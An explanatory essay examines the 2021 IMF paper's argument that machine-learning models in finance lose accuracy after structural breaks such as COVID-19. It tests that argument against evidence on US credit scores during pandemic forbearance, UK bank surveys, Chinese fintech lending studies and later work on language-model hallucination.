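# El Bachir Boukherouaa on AI robustness and data shifts in finance after COVID-19

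## What the 2021 IMF paper says about robustness

A machine learning (ML) model is a program that learns from past data how to predict an outcome. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will default, investment firms use them to manage portfolios, and some central banks have tried using them to estimate economic growth before the official figures appear. All of these users rely on patterns in the old data continuing to hold in the new. When the patterns change, as they can in a financial crisis or a pandemic, a model may keep producing predictions that look normal but are wrong. Robustness here means a model's ability to stay accurate when its data change.

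*Powering the Digital Economy*, a survey of AI in finance, includes a short version of this worry. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors the world economy, published the survey in October 2021. El Bachir Boukherouaa and Ghiath Shabsigh prepared it with six IMF colleagues, and its views are their own, not the IMF's. In December 2023, Boukherouaa was chief of the Data and Economics Division in the IMF's IT department, according to The AI Summit New York's speaker page *EL Bachir Boukherouaa*.

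Robustness gets about a page in the paper, and the argument about changing data takes up one paragraph of it. The first half of the paper describes how banks, investment firms, supervisors and central banks use AI. The second half covers the risks, including biased decisions, models that nobody can explain, cyberattacks, loss of privacy and threats to financial stability. The paper also uses "robustness" to mean resistance to cyberattack and protection of privacy. The executive summary highlights those two meanings and omits the argument about changing data.

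### How a model learns

Boukherouaa and his co-authors explain in an annex that all machine learning consists of learning a mapping from inputs to outputs. For a lender, the inputs (called features) might be a borrower's income, debts and record of missed payments, and the output is whether the borrower later defaulted. Credit models mostly use supervised learning, in which the model learns from past cases that include both the inputs and the output.

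A developer chooses the features, a learning algorithm and a measure of performance. The algorithm adjusts the model on training data, a set of past cases, until its predictions match the known outcomes well by that measure. The developer then tries the model on test data, which are past cases not used in training. A good score on the test data is the usual evidence that the model has learned a general pattern and has not just memorised its examples.

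The authors distinguish learning from what they call fitting. If an analyst already knows the form of a relationship, such as default risk rising in a straight line with debt, the analyst only has to estimate the numbers. A learning algorithm doesn't need a known form, so it can find relationships that nobody thought to look for. But it may also find correlations whose cause nobody knows, as the authors warn elsewhere in the paper. A lender who doesn't know why a pattern holds will also struggle to tell when it will stop holding.

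### From stable data to a structural break

Boukherouaa and his coauthors write that AI and ML systems in finance have performed well where the data are fairly stable and give reliable signals. They say the models can adjust to slowly changing trends without losing much accuracy. They do not explain how, but the usual method is retraining. If a lender rebuilds its model every month on the last five years of data, the training data will come to reflect a gradual change. An abrupt change is much harder to handle, because one month after it happens, 59 of the 60 months in the training data still describe the old conditions.

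Boukherouaa and co-authors describe a problem they call a structural shift, which economists often call a structural break. This is a sudden change in how the data behave, so that past relationships no longer hold. A signal that used to be reliable becomes unreliable, or correlations in people's behaviour shift significantly. The model keeps applying the outdated relationships it learned, so its accuracy falls. Their example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which hurt ML models because nobody had trained them for such an event.

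They want the industry and its regulators to minimise the "false signals" that models give in such periods. They do not define the phrase, but in lending it would presumably cover both a safe score for someone about to default and a risky score for someone who would have repaid.

Two terms from the wider machine learning literature make the paper's argument more precise, though the paper doesn't use them. Data drift is a change in P(*x*), the distribution of the inputs *x* that a model receives. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome *y*, expressed as P(*y* | *x*), the probability of the outcome given those inputs.

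Suppose a lender's model has learned default rates of 20% for borrowers who recently missed a payment and 2% for everyone else. If 10% of borrowers have missed a payment, the model predicts that 3.8% of all borrowers will default (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%). In an example of data drift, the share with a missed payment then rises to 30% while both default rates stay the same. Defaults rise to 7.4%, and the model predicts this correctly because the rates it learned still hold.

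Suppose instead that the mix of borrowers stays the same, but a wave of layoffs raises the default rate among people with clean records from 2% to 8%. This is concept drift, and the model still predicts an overall default rate of 3.8% when the actual rate has reached 9.2%.

The paragraph on robustness is mainly about concept drift. Data drift can also harm a model's performance when new inputs lie so far outside the training data that the model has to extrapolate.

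The same warning appears in two earlier parts of the paper. Discussing investment and banking, Boukherouaa and colleagues say that models may perform poorly after large, sudden movements in the input data break established correlations, for example in a crisis. Inaccurate decisions could then harm financial institutions or their clients. This version of the warning does not separate data drift from concept drift, which is reasonable because a crisis will often bring both.

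For central banks the authors see a particular difficulty. AI might help these institutions to spot a build-up of risk across the financial system and to respond faster when a crisis comes. The Dutch central bank, for instance, was exploring whether AI could detect liquidity problems at banks ahead of a run by depositors. But ML algorithms remain susceptible to sudden structural shifts from unforeseen events, and the errors could undermine the very crisis monitoring that a central bank wanted them for. The authors did not think this urgent in 2021, because central banks had been slow to adopt the technology. (They also warn, under financial stability, that wrong ML assessments in a rare and extreme event could spread the shock.)

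A table of risks at the end of the paper lists "performance robustness" among those that come from the algorithm, and describes it as "Inability to recognize structural shifts in the data". The main text makes a slightly different claim, that accuracy falls. Both are true of an ordinary credit model, which returns a score in the same format whatever has happened to the economy. Attributing the risk to the algorithm is more debatable. In the lender example, the algorithm worked as intended, and a different one trained on the same data would have made much the same mistake.

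The annex on learning says that the ability to learn makes AI systems "more adaptable to new states of the world" than early AI systems, which followed if-then rules written by human experts and were close to useless in situations outside those rules. This seems to conflict with the paper's concerns about robustness, but the two are compatible because an ML model can adapt to a new state of the world only once it has data from that state. Until then, it copes about as badly as the old rules did. The paper also doesn't claim that older statistical methods would cope better. Its pages on forecasting cite evidence that ML often beats linear regression in robustness as well as accuracy.

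### Overfitting, and why a good test score is not enough

The annex also describes overfitting, a more familiar failure in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases of the same kind. The model has learned chance features of its examples along with the real pattern. For example, a credit model might treat a postcode as risky because three people there happened to default.

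To avoid this, the authors say, a researcher may choose a model that does less well on the training data but keeps its performance on the test data. They call this the bias-variance trade-off. Bias here is the gap between an estimator's average result and the true value, which the authors distinguish from unfair treatment of a group of people. Variance is how much the model's predictions would change if the developer drew a different set of training cases.

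The annex contains no formula, but the standard one is short. When a model predicts a number, its expected squared error on a new case is

bias² + variance + noise,

where noise is the randomness in the outcome that no model can predict. A very flexible model tends to have low bias and high variance, and a rigid model the reverse. The developer looks for the amount of flexibility that makes the sum smallest. All this assumes that the relationship in the new case is the one that produced the training data. After a structural break that assumption is false, and a developer can balance bias against variance perfectly and still end up with a bad model.

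Some invented figures show the difference. Model A scores 99% on its training data and 80% on its test data, a 19-point gap that shows overfitting. Model B scores 90% and 89%. A bank should pick B, as the annex's reasoning implies, but B's accuracy could still fall to 70% after a structural break.

The test could not have revealed this weakness, because the test data came from the same calm years as the training data. More data from those years would probably help A, since chance patterns tend to average out in a larger sample, but it would not help B. Only cases from after the break, or from a very similar earlier upheaval, could reveal the problem.

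The paper never draws this distinction explicitly, and it uses the word "robustness" for both properties. In the annex, "robustness in performance" means holding up on test data, while in the main text robustness means holding up through a structural shift. A reader who put the two passages together might conclude that choosing B over A ensures both kinds of robustness. In fairness, the paper is a nontechnical survey, and its explanation of the pandemic failures, that the models had no training for such an event, is right for B, though it would be wrong for A.

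### Generative AI and hallucination

In August 2023, about nine months after the launch of ChatGPT, the two lead authors restated the argument about structural shifts almost unchanged in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Shabsigh and Boukherouaa 2023), but left the pandemic example out of the robustness section. They wrote that the models "seem to" perform well in stable conditions, whereas in 2021 they had written that the models did. They also defined robustness more clearly, to cover the accuracy of a model's output, particularly in a changing environment, and the governance that guards against unethical use.

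The note's new claim is that generative AI has a different robustness problem. Generative AI creates new content, such as text, whereas a credit model only predicts an outcome. Its core is the large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and builds an answer one word at a time. Such a system can give a wrong but plausible answer and then produce confident-sounding text in support of it, which is usually called hallucination.

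Shabsigh and Boukherouaa attributed the difference to the data environment and to how the system produces its output. Developers can select a credit model's training data with some care, but a language model's training data are so broad and varied that selection is far harder, and tracing an answer back to its source is harder still. A language model generates new text from probabilities, and the models Shabsigh and Boukherouaa described could not check that text against the facts. They acknowledged that nobody fully understood the cause of hallucination. The proposed factors they mentioned included mismatches between source and reference data, which can occur in very large data sets, and the way developers build and train the model.

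A credit model fails in a structural break because the world has changed, but a language model can hallucinate even when nothing has changed. The authors feared that a bank might act on an AI system's false risk report based on market sentiment, or on a false customer profile pieced together from online sources, and that a chatbot might recommend the wrong product to a customer who did not know better. They thought that systems for use inside a single firm, with narrower and better training data, could reduce the problem, but they did not expect it to go away in the foreseeable future.

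Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) later tested a related problem in *StatGPT* and found that chatbots often give plausible but incorrect figures when asked about official statistics. According to a blog post about the work, Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026), the researchers asked ChatGPT 25 times for a table of G7 growth rates for 2018 to 2025, specifying the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* as the source. The answers were correct 34% of the time when they repeated the request within one conversation and 17% of the time when they started a new conversation for each request. When they loaded the report itself into ChatGPT, accuracy was 14%.

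These percentages presumably count individual figures (a full table has 56), because marking each of ten tables as right or wrong could not give 34%. The last result is the least reliable, since only five of the requests included the report, and all three results describe ChatGPT from early 2026 or earlier. Still, the task involved no structural break, since the correct numbers were in a published document.

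As a remedy, Tebrake and colleagues propose using the language model only to translate the user's question into a query to an official database, instead of asking it for numbers. The database then returns the published figure. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa had sketched a similar system in an appendix to the 2023 note, in which a language model interprets the question and a structured store of facts supplies the answer.

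That works for figures that already exist, but people also use language models to forecast, and the two robustness problems are harder to separate there. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for real-time forecasts of US inflation and found them largely inaccurate and stale. Yet when prompts asked the model to forecast as if from an earlier date, the forecasts were about as good as existing benchmarks, probably in part because the model's training text already contained what happened after that date. If so, this test has a different flaw from the one that hid model B's weakness, but the user still sees a good score on past data and gets poor predictions on new data.

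## What the pandemic did to US credit scores and UK bank models

Boukherouaa and colleagues support the pandemic example in *Powering the Digital Economy* with one sentence. They write that US credit scores improved in the acute phase of the crisis, despite record job losses and "rising defaults", because the scoring algorithms did not capture temporary relief measures. They cite a speech by Patrick Harker and an article from the Bank of England.

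A US credit score is a number, usually between 300 and 850, that summarises how a person has handled debt. Lenders treat a higher score as a sign of lower risk. Scoring companies calculate it from records that lenders send to credit bureaus such as Equifax and TransUnion. Payment history matters most, along with the amount owed and card utilisation, the share of a credit card limit in use.

Harker, then president of the Philadelphia Fed (one of the regional banks of the US central bank), opened a conference on AI in September 2020. He said that many algorithms had performed worse in the pandemic because the circumstances were new to them, and he gave credit scores as his example. Scores had generally risen even though 22 million jobs had been lost. Delinquencies (late payments) were "actually down", he explained, because the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, had mandated forbearance,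 which lets borrowers pause or reduce loan payments for a time. The algorithms therefore produced lower default probabilities.

So the IMF paper has defaults moving in the wrong direction. Figures from FICO (2021), the company behind the most widely used US credit score, match Harker's account. Between April 2020 and April 2021, the average score rose from 708 to 716, while the share of people with a recent payment at least 90 days late fell from 7.9% to 5.4%. The error matters because rising defaults would have meant that the improving scores were already failing, whereas any failure was still to come.

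The other citation is also misplaced. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, a Bank of England article by Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), reports a survey of banks operating in the UK and doesn't discuss US credit scores. It is more directly relevant to the general claim about ML than the scores are.

### How payment relief can mislead a model

Suppose the lender from the earlier example has 1,000 borrowers, 900 with clean records and 100 with missed payments. At default rates of 2% and 20%, the model predicts 38 defaults (18 + 20).

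A relief programme now hides the missed payments of 50 borrowers. The model receives 950 clean records and 50 bad ones, so it predicts 29 defaults, 19 from the clean records and 10 from the bad ones. Whether that prediction is wrong depends on how the relief affected those 50 borrowers and when defaults are counted.

| Situation | Predicted defaults | Recorded defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Before relief | 38 | 38 |
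| During relief, if none of the 50 can record a default | 29 | 28 |
| After relief, if it made the 50 as safe as other clean borrowers | 29 | 29 |
| After relief, if it only hid their trouble | 29 | 38 |

In the last case the model misses nine defaults, about a quarter of the total. Its ranking mostly holds, meaning it still puts riskier borrowers below safer ones. Borrowers with apparently clean records default at a rate of 2.9% (28 of 950), still far below the 20% of the others. But its calibration fails, meaning it gets the level of default wrong, and a lender that set its interest rates for a 2% default rate would be charging too little. This is technically concept drift, since a clean record no longer implies the same risk, but only the record-keeping has changed, not the borrowers.

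### Why the scores rose

Harker attributes the rise in credit scores mainly to forbearance. The CARES Act required lenders to report most loans in forbearance as current, even when the borrower was paying nothing. Federal Reserve economists Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) also argued, in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, that this largely drove the increase. Scores rose most among the people who had started lowest. Within the bottom quarter of borrowers, delinquencies fell most on mortgages and student loans, the two kinds of debt for which the law mandated forbearance. Goodman and colleagues concluded that recent payment history had probably become a less reliable signal of risk, which is the mechanism the IMF paper describes.

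New York Fed economists compared mortgage borrowers in Liberty Street Economics' *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021). In the year from March 2020, credit scores rose by 14 points on average for those who took forbearance and by 7 points for those who never did. Subprime mortgage borrowers, with scores below 620, gained 57 points. The difference between 14 and 7 doesn't isolate the effect of forbearance, because people with low scores were more likely to take it and also had more room to improve. But scores also rose for borrowers who never took forbearance, so something besides their own mortgage relief was raising them.

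*Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, a Boston Fed paper by Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), suggests that credit scores rose mostly because card debt fell. Lockdowns left people with less to spend money on, government payments gave many of them more money, and card balances fell. Changes in card debt explained 20–25% of the variation in how households' scores changed between March and June 2020, compared with 2–5% each for mortgages, car loans and consumer finance loans. A 10-percentage-point drop in card utilisation was associated with a 9-point rise in score. Kowalik, Liu and Wang roughly estimate that lower utilisation accounted for about 30% of the rise among the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40–45% among the rest.

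They also found that forbearance protected credit scores. In 2019, missing a quarter of mortgage payments lowered a household's score by 11 to 14 points. In 2020, a household that did the same under forbearance lost about one point. These households made up less than 2% of the sample, so the protection had little effect on the average score, which rose by 4.4 points between March and June and would have risen by 4.14 without it.

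However, the calculation leaves out student loans, a large omission. Kowalik and colleagues excluded them because the government had suspended payments on all the loans it held. Daniel Cooper and Maddie Haddix later studied the borrowers with paused loans, about 38 million people, in the Boston Fed's *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers’ Credit Access* (2025). The pause also removed old student-loan defaults from credit records. Among borrowers aged 25 to 40, scores quickly rose by an average of 33 points for those who had such a default and 14 points for those who didn't.

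The pause also freed an average of $280 a month for each borrower who had been making payments. Anyone who used that money to pay down a credit card would count towards the fall in card utilisation in the earlier Boston Fed paper, so the two explanations partly overlap. None of these studies cleanly separates the causes, but it seems that Harker's explanation was incomplete and that a good part of the rise came from people actually owing less on their cards. A score that rises for that reason is working as designed, even if the improvement is temporary.

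### What happened as relief ended

Goodman and colleagues expected the gains to reverse once support ended, unless jobs recovered strongly or something else kept borrowers up to date on their payments. In its 2025 report *FICO Score Credit Insights*, FICO put the national average score at 715 in April 2025, only one point below its level four years earlier and still above the 708 of April 2020.

The trouble was concentrated among people whose scores had recently jumped. In *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise*, a 2023 St. Louis Fed essay, Sánchez and Mori looked at people whose score had been below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. Before the pandemic, card delinquency in this group had followed much the same pattern as in the whole population. Afterwards the gap widened and stayed unusually wide. The economists call this "suggestive evidence" that people who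 improved their scores in the pandemic were less financially stable than earlier improvers. That wording is about right, since they compared two lines on a chart and did not control for inflation or other factors that hit poorer borrowers harder in 2022.

TransUnion's *More Consumers Migrating to Higher Credit Scores Since Beginning of Pandemic*, a press release on the credit bureau's own research, gives more precise figures for people who had recently moved up to a higher score. Such a borrower with a score of 670 in the third quarter of 2021 went on to miss payments on cards and personal loans about as often as someone with 645 in 2017 or 2018. For car loans the gap was 10 points. Press reports usually applied the 25-point gap too broadly. *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*, a Fox Business story in the Mammoth Times, reported that cards and personal loans opened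 in mid-2021 were performing like those of borrowers with scores 25 points lower, without limiting this to people whose scores had recently risen.

TransUnion also said that many borrowers with improved scores were performing as they should, and that scores still ranked people very well. It sells both scores and the extra data that the release advises lenders to buy, so it has a commercial interest in defending the scores and in recommending the data. Even so, the 25-point gap is good evidence of miscalibration in a particular group, of the kind in the last row of the table.

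It is less clear whether the higher scores misled lenders. Early in the pandemic, lenders evidently did not take them at face value. Goodman and colleagues found that the success rate of credit applications fell sharply among low-scoring borrowers, and that lending to the people whose scores had risen most stayed flat. Credit did increase later. Cooper and Haddix found that the average card limit of student-loan holders rose from $12,000 at the end of 2019 to $14,000 in early 2024. The average for people of the same age without student loans rose only from $13,400 to $13,600. The increase was largest among borrowers whose old defaults the pause had erased.

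Student loan payments resumed in late 2023, but new delinquencies appeared in credit files only from February 2025. Within three months, 6.1 million people had a delinquency added, according to FICO, and their scores fell by 69 points on average. Kelley Blue Book, a car-pricing company, reported in 2025 on an analysis suggesting that many of these people were still paying their car loans on time, so a car lender that relied on the new scores could have made the opposite error and overestimated their risk.

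### Model, data or neither

The Equifax Risk Score, which the Federal Reserve studies used, estimates the chance that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within the next 24 months. A score calculated in June 2020 therefore covered the period to June 2022. Missed payments on federal student loans could not reach the credit file in that time, so a lower predicted probability was correct for a borrower whose only difficulty was such a loan.

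FICO's evidence points the same way. It compared car loans in the year from April 2020 with those of the year before, and reported that the odds of repayment at a given score had "improved rather than deteriorated". If anything, the scores slightly overstated the risk. But FICO judged repayment from the same credit files in which lenders had to report paused loans as current, so its test cannot distinguish a borrower who has recovered from one whose financial trouble is hidden by a paused loan. FICO also said that the improvement might depend on continued support.

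So while relief lasted, credit scores still predicted what the records would show. Harker's claim that the algorithms had already deteriorated is hard to support, unless he meant that they no longer measured people's underlying ability to pay. This does not apply to scores calculated in late 2021, because much of their 24-month window fell after most of the relief had ended. The TransUnion result comes from loans scored in that later period.

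That error came partly from the data and partly from the score's design. The law told lenders to report something that wasn't true in the ordinary sense, and no model can recover information that has been deleted. But credit files can still carry a note that a loan is in forbearance, and FICO's slides say that such notes do not affect its score. The notes are optional, so a model that used them would have had incomplete data. FICO's decision to ignore them was also defensible because a score that marked people down for taking forbearance would have undone part of what Congress was trying to do.

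Kowalik defended the model in the Boston Fed's *Why did credit scores rise for households with low credit ratings*, a summary of his team's paper, by saying that the relationship between card use and scores was the same as before the pandemic. That is true, but it only shows that the formula responded to its inputs in the usual way, as a fixed formula always does, even when its predictions are wrong.

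Research on natural disasters helps explain why ranking held up so well. In *Credit Reporting Relief from Natural Disasters*, Guttman-Kenney (2025) used US credit files to measure how much predictive power lenders would lose if the files left out missed payments. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen future delinquent a worse score than a randomly chosen reliable payer. Masking every delinquency reduced the AUC by only 1.0%, presumably because people who miss payments tend to look risky in other ways, such as owing a lot on their cards. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, though, and Guttman-Kenney warns that so many policies were introduced at once in the pandemic that their separate effects are hard to evaluate.

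The damaged records can also mislead models that lenders build later. Support kept many risky borrowers from defaulting in 2020 and 2021, so a model trained on those years may learn that such borrowers are safe. Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, tried to correct for this using mortgage data from Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company. The method first estimates how good or bad conditions were each month, then has the model learn only how borrowers differed from one another given those conditions.

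The correction made little difference in calm years. In 2020–21 it raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of ranking from 0 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect order, by about 0.28, a very large gain. The gain was similar for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and for an ML method built from decision trees, so pandemic data evidently caused trouble for both. The test used each month's actual conditions, which a lender would have to forecast, and Breeden works for a modelling firm.

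### How much machine learning the scores contained

The scores mostly did not use ML in 2020, so this evidence has limited bearing on it. FICO's score is a system of scorecards, each of which adds up points for a borrower's characteristics. In a 2018 post, *Can Machine Learning Build a Better FICO Score?*, FICO described rebuilding its latest version with neural networks and decision trees. It decided against adopting them because the accuracy gain was under 2% and the results would have been hard to explain to consumers and regulators. In a later post, *Can unconstrained AI/ML expand access to credit?*, FICO said it uses ML to gain insights into the data, but not to set the final weights.

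The line between traditional scorecards and machine learning is not sharp. In *Evolving Landscape of Machine Learning Relative to the FICO Score*, from about 2024, FICO says that AI is "not used in the final version" of the algorithm, but that its developers use constrained, interpretable ML techniques to find predictive features. Even so, the product that lenders used in 2020 was a traditional scorecard, and many used old versions. According to Milliman's *Cracking the tape* (2024), mortgage lenders were still relying on "Classic FICO", as they had for decades.

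The main exception was a rival score, VantageScore 4.0. In 2017 VantageScore called it the only score available across all three national credit bureaus to use ML. The company used ML to help develop, not replace, the scorecards for consumers with limited credit histories, especially those whose files had not been updated in six months. The Equifax score is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how it was built, though the Philadelphia Fed (2024) describes it as representative of generic commercial scores.

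The credit-score example therefore shows what can happen to any model whose weights come from past data. It gives no reason to think that ML makes the problem worse. Harker went from discussing AI to discussing "the currently used algorithms" without saying that the two were the same, and the IMF paper treated his remarks about those algorithms as evidence about ML.

### What UK banks reported

In August 2020 the Bank of England, which supervises UK banks, asked banks and insurers about ML in a voluntary survey. Bholat and colleagues excluded the six insurers that replied because they were too few to represent their sector. The 26 banks that replied, 17 British and nine foreign, held about 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% of them, or about nine banks, said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their ML models.

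This is better evidence for the IMF paper's claim than anything about credit scores, but it is limited. Banks could describe the effect only as large or small. Nobody measured how much accuracy the models had lost or whether the loss had cost any money. The Bank of England acknowledged this in the article and in a short follow-up, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), which also called for more continuous monitoring. The question covered all of a bank's existing ML and data science applications, which at UK banks included tools for answering customers and detecting money laundering, so the nine banks were not necessarily describing credit risk models. In August 2020, five months into the pandemic, few loans had had time to go bad.

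Bholat and colleagues at the Bank thought the harm was likely caused by large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which meant that models needed recalibrating. They added that this applied to traditional models as well as ML. The explanation was their own and did not come from the banks' answers.

Half of the banks said that ML and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said they had become less important. Some were already using ML to process the many applications for government-guaranteed loans. The government covered all of the lender's losses on the smallest of these, Bounce Back Loans, and nobody assessed the borrower's creditworthiness, so a failing credit model would have done no harm.

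The questionnaire had no question about how traditional models had performed, so it is unclear whether nine banks out of 26 is a better or worse record than those models had.

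## Whether machine learning does worse than older models in a crisis

The Bank of England researchers thought that traditional models also needed recalibrating in 2020, so the pandemic failures alone don't show that ML performs worse in a crisis. Testing that requires comparing how well both kinds of model assess the same borrowers before and after a shock, and such comparisons are scarce. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, a 2026 paper, describes a long history of comparisons between credit-scoring methods, including one of 41 methods on eight datasets, but only "a smaller body of work" on shifts in the data.

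### Why flexibility might hurt or help

A traditional scorecard usually gives a characteristic the same number of points regardless of the borrower's other characteristics, while a flexible ML model can learn from combinations of them. Suppose that in calm years, restaurant owners with fast-growing card debt repay reliably because most of them are borrowing to expand. An ML model can learn this exception to the rule that growing card debt is a bad sign. Then a lockdown closes the restaurants, and the owners whose card debt is growing are now the ones who can't pay the rent. The scorecard correctly rates them as risky, but only because it never learned the exception.

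A flexible machine learning model may contain many such exceptions, and a crisis could reverse many of them at once. This differs from overfitting because the patterns were real before the crisis.

Methods based on decision trees have a further weakness. A random forest, one of the most common ML methods, averages the predictions of many trees. Each tree sorts past cases into groups and predicts the average outcome of the group that a new case falls into, so the forest can never predict anything more extreme than the outcomes in its training data. If unemployment stayed between 4% and 8% in that data, the forest cannot forecast 12%, whatever its inputs. A linear regression can, because it extends a line beyond the range of the data. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, a study of UK forecasting, includes a modified forest with a small linear model inside each group. Earlier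 work had found that this modified forest forecast the surge in unemployment in the Great Recession better than a plain forest.

One argument for ML is that its models can use far more inputs than a scorecard, some of them more recent. A lender that sees a shop's daily sales will notice a collapse in them within days, while a missed loan payment may take months to reach a credit file.

Fresher inputs help with data drift but much less with concept drift. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) tracked both in Brazilian credit data and gives some evidence of which the pandemic brought. After February 2020, a larger share of the total shift came from the outcomes, including their relationship to the inputs. The researchers speculate that measures to help consumers were responsible. If the same happened elsewhere, fresher inputs would have solved only part of the problem.

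Boukherouaa and colleagues' evidence for ML's robustness relative to linear regression comes from *Deus ex Machina?* (Bolhuis and Rayner, 2020), which forecasts economic growth, not loan defaults. Its methods cut forecast errors for Turkey by at least 30% compared with traditional models. The paper also reports better predictions of economic volatility, which is presumably what "robustness" refers to. But an economy can be volatile without any change in the relationships between its variables, and the paper came out in February 2020, too early to include the pandemic.

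### One shock at two Chinese lenders

The most direct evidence on lending comes from China. On 17 November 2017, its central bank issued draft rules against shadow banking, or lending outside the regulated banks. The rules were largely unexpected and cut off much of online lenders' funding. Growth in total credit fell by four percentage points in less than a year, and many small businesses defaulted when they could not renew their loans.

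Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, used this shock to test the credit scoring of an anonymous online lender. Boukherouaa and his co-authors list the study among their references but do not mention it in their section on robustness. The study covers about 344,000 personal loans from May to September 2017, with repayment records to October 2018. The lender scored borrowers with a machine learning method based on decision trees. For comparison, the researchers fitted two logistic regressions, one using only credit card and bank information and the other adding data from phones and online shopping.

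In *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied 1.8 million loans to small firms by MYbank, an online bank affiliated with the e-commerce company Alibaba. They compared a traditional scorecard with a random forest, trying each with traditional data alone and then with MYbank's own data on sales, payments and customer ratings. They trained the models on loans made from March to May 2017 and tested them on loans from July and August.

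Both studies measure ranking by the AUC, on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Over all the loans tested, the results were:

| Model | Personal loans | MYbank loans |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, traditional data | 0.594 | 0.725 |
| Older method, all data | 0.607 | 0.764 |
| ML, traditional data | not tested | 0.802 |
| ML, all data | 0.639 | 0.841 |

In both columns, the algorithm contributed more than the extra data. At MYbank, switching from the scorecard to the forest added about 0.08 with either set of data, and the extra data added about 0.04.

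The shock widened machine learning's lead over the older models at both lenders. At MYbank, the forest with all data led the scorecard with traditional data by 0.11 in October and November 2017 and by 0.14 in the next two months. The part of that lead due to the algorithm rose from 0.07 to 0.09, and the part due to the data rose from 0.04 to 0.05. At the other lender, all three models ranked borrowers less accurately after the shock, but the ML score worsened less than the other two. Its lead over the regression with the same data had not been statistically significant before the shock.

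ML's performance fell in this shock too, but by less than that of the older methods. This is good evidence against the idea that flexible models are bound to fail first. Retraining after the shock probably doesn't explain the result, at least for the personal loans, because the lender used the score to decide whether to lend, so the scores in the study dated from before the shock. The regressions had an unfair advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same loans they were tested on, including defaults that came after November. When the researchers instead fitted the regressions to 10,000 customers from 2015 and 2016, the ML score still performed better, and its lead widened significantly after the shock.

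The lender's model had advantages too. The lender had more training data than the researchers used, and the comparison used the 20 variables it had picked for its own model. Gambacorta and colleagues acknowledge that the lender's staff drew on their experience when choosing variables and weights, so some of the gain attributed to the algorithm may come from human judgement.

The MYbank test is less clear about retraining. The loans lasted a year, so the ones in the training data ran until the spring of 2018. Huang and colleagues do not mention cutting off the repayment records at the shock. If they didn't cut them off, their models had already learned from some of the defaults that followed the shock.

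Neither study provides much evidence about calibration. Gambacorta and colleagues came closest to testing it when they compared what each model had predicted for borrowers who defaulted. With the regression that used all the data, the median prediction fell from 24.5% for those who defaulted just before the shock to 23.9% for those who defaulted just after it, while predictions based on the ML score barely changed. That favours ML, but by less than a percentage point. The researchers had also turned the ML score into a probability by fitting it to the same loans, including the defaults, which would have hidden most errors in the overall level of the predictions.

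The two studies are also not independent confirmations, because they share two authors, Yiping Huang and Han Qiu, and examine the same shock. The abstract of the MYbank study refers to "periods of large exogenous shocks", but the study tests only one shock, in November 2017, and it wasn't large for MYbank. The bank's share of bad loans rose from 1.23% to 1.3% over the following year.

Huang and colleagues report that the share stayed below 2% in the early months of the pandemic, but this is weak evidence about the model. MYbank's loans were tiny, averaging about $380, and most were very short-term. The bank could also punish defaulters by downgrading their shops on Alibaba, a threat that would keep many people paying whatever their score. Huang and colleagues say the approach still needs testing in other kinds of financial shock.

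### Bond spreads in the pandemic

*Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study, does cover the pandemic. It compared seven ML methods with a simple regression that used only a bond's credit rating. The models predicted credit spreads, the extra interest investors demand for holding a company's bonds instead of the government's, for 2,636 bonds issued by listed Chinese companies.

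Their main measure is the share of the benchmark's squared error that a model removes:

1 − (model's squared error ÷ benchmark's squared error).

A score of 0.5 means the model halved the error, and a negative score means it did worse than the rating alone. The models predict the size of the spread, so errors in the overall level lower their scores but don't affect the AUC.

Three of the seven "ML" methods are really linear regressions with a penalty that keeps the weights small. This makes it possible to separate the algorithm from the data, by comparing one of them, the elastic net, with the random forest:

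| Model | Trade conflict, 2018–19 | Pandemic, 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, traditional data | −0.006 | 0.072 |
| Elastic net, all data | 0.240 | 0.341 |
| Random forest, traditional data | 0.223 | 0.293 |
| Random forest, all data | 0.490 | 0.532 |
| Average of seven, traditional data | −0.030 | 0.143 |
| Average of seven, all data | 0.294 | 0.421 |

The extra data are 30 facts about each company that don't appear in its accounts, such as who owns it and how well it discloses information. Averaged over the seven methods, these data account for about two-thirds of the improvement in the pandemic. The split is more even for the forest alone, which beat the elastic net by 0.22 on the same traditional data and gained another 0.24 from the extra data.

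ML came closest to doing worse than older models during the trade conflict between China and the US. With traditional data, four of the seven methods did worse than a regression with a single input. But three of those four were the linear ones, so the result hardly supports the worry about flexibility. A more likely cause is that the methods had to estimate weights for 137 indicators from six months of data.

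The six-month training window matters even more for the pandemic result. Wu and colleagues retrained every model each month on the previous half-year of data. From July 2020, the training data came entirely from the pandemic period, which covers 30 of the 36 months they tested in that period. They give no separate figures for the first half of 2020, when the break happened. They therefore mostly tested how well ML works once it has data from the new conditions, and Boukherouaa and his co-authors never doubted that it could adapt to those.

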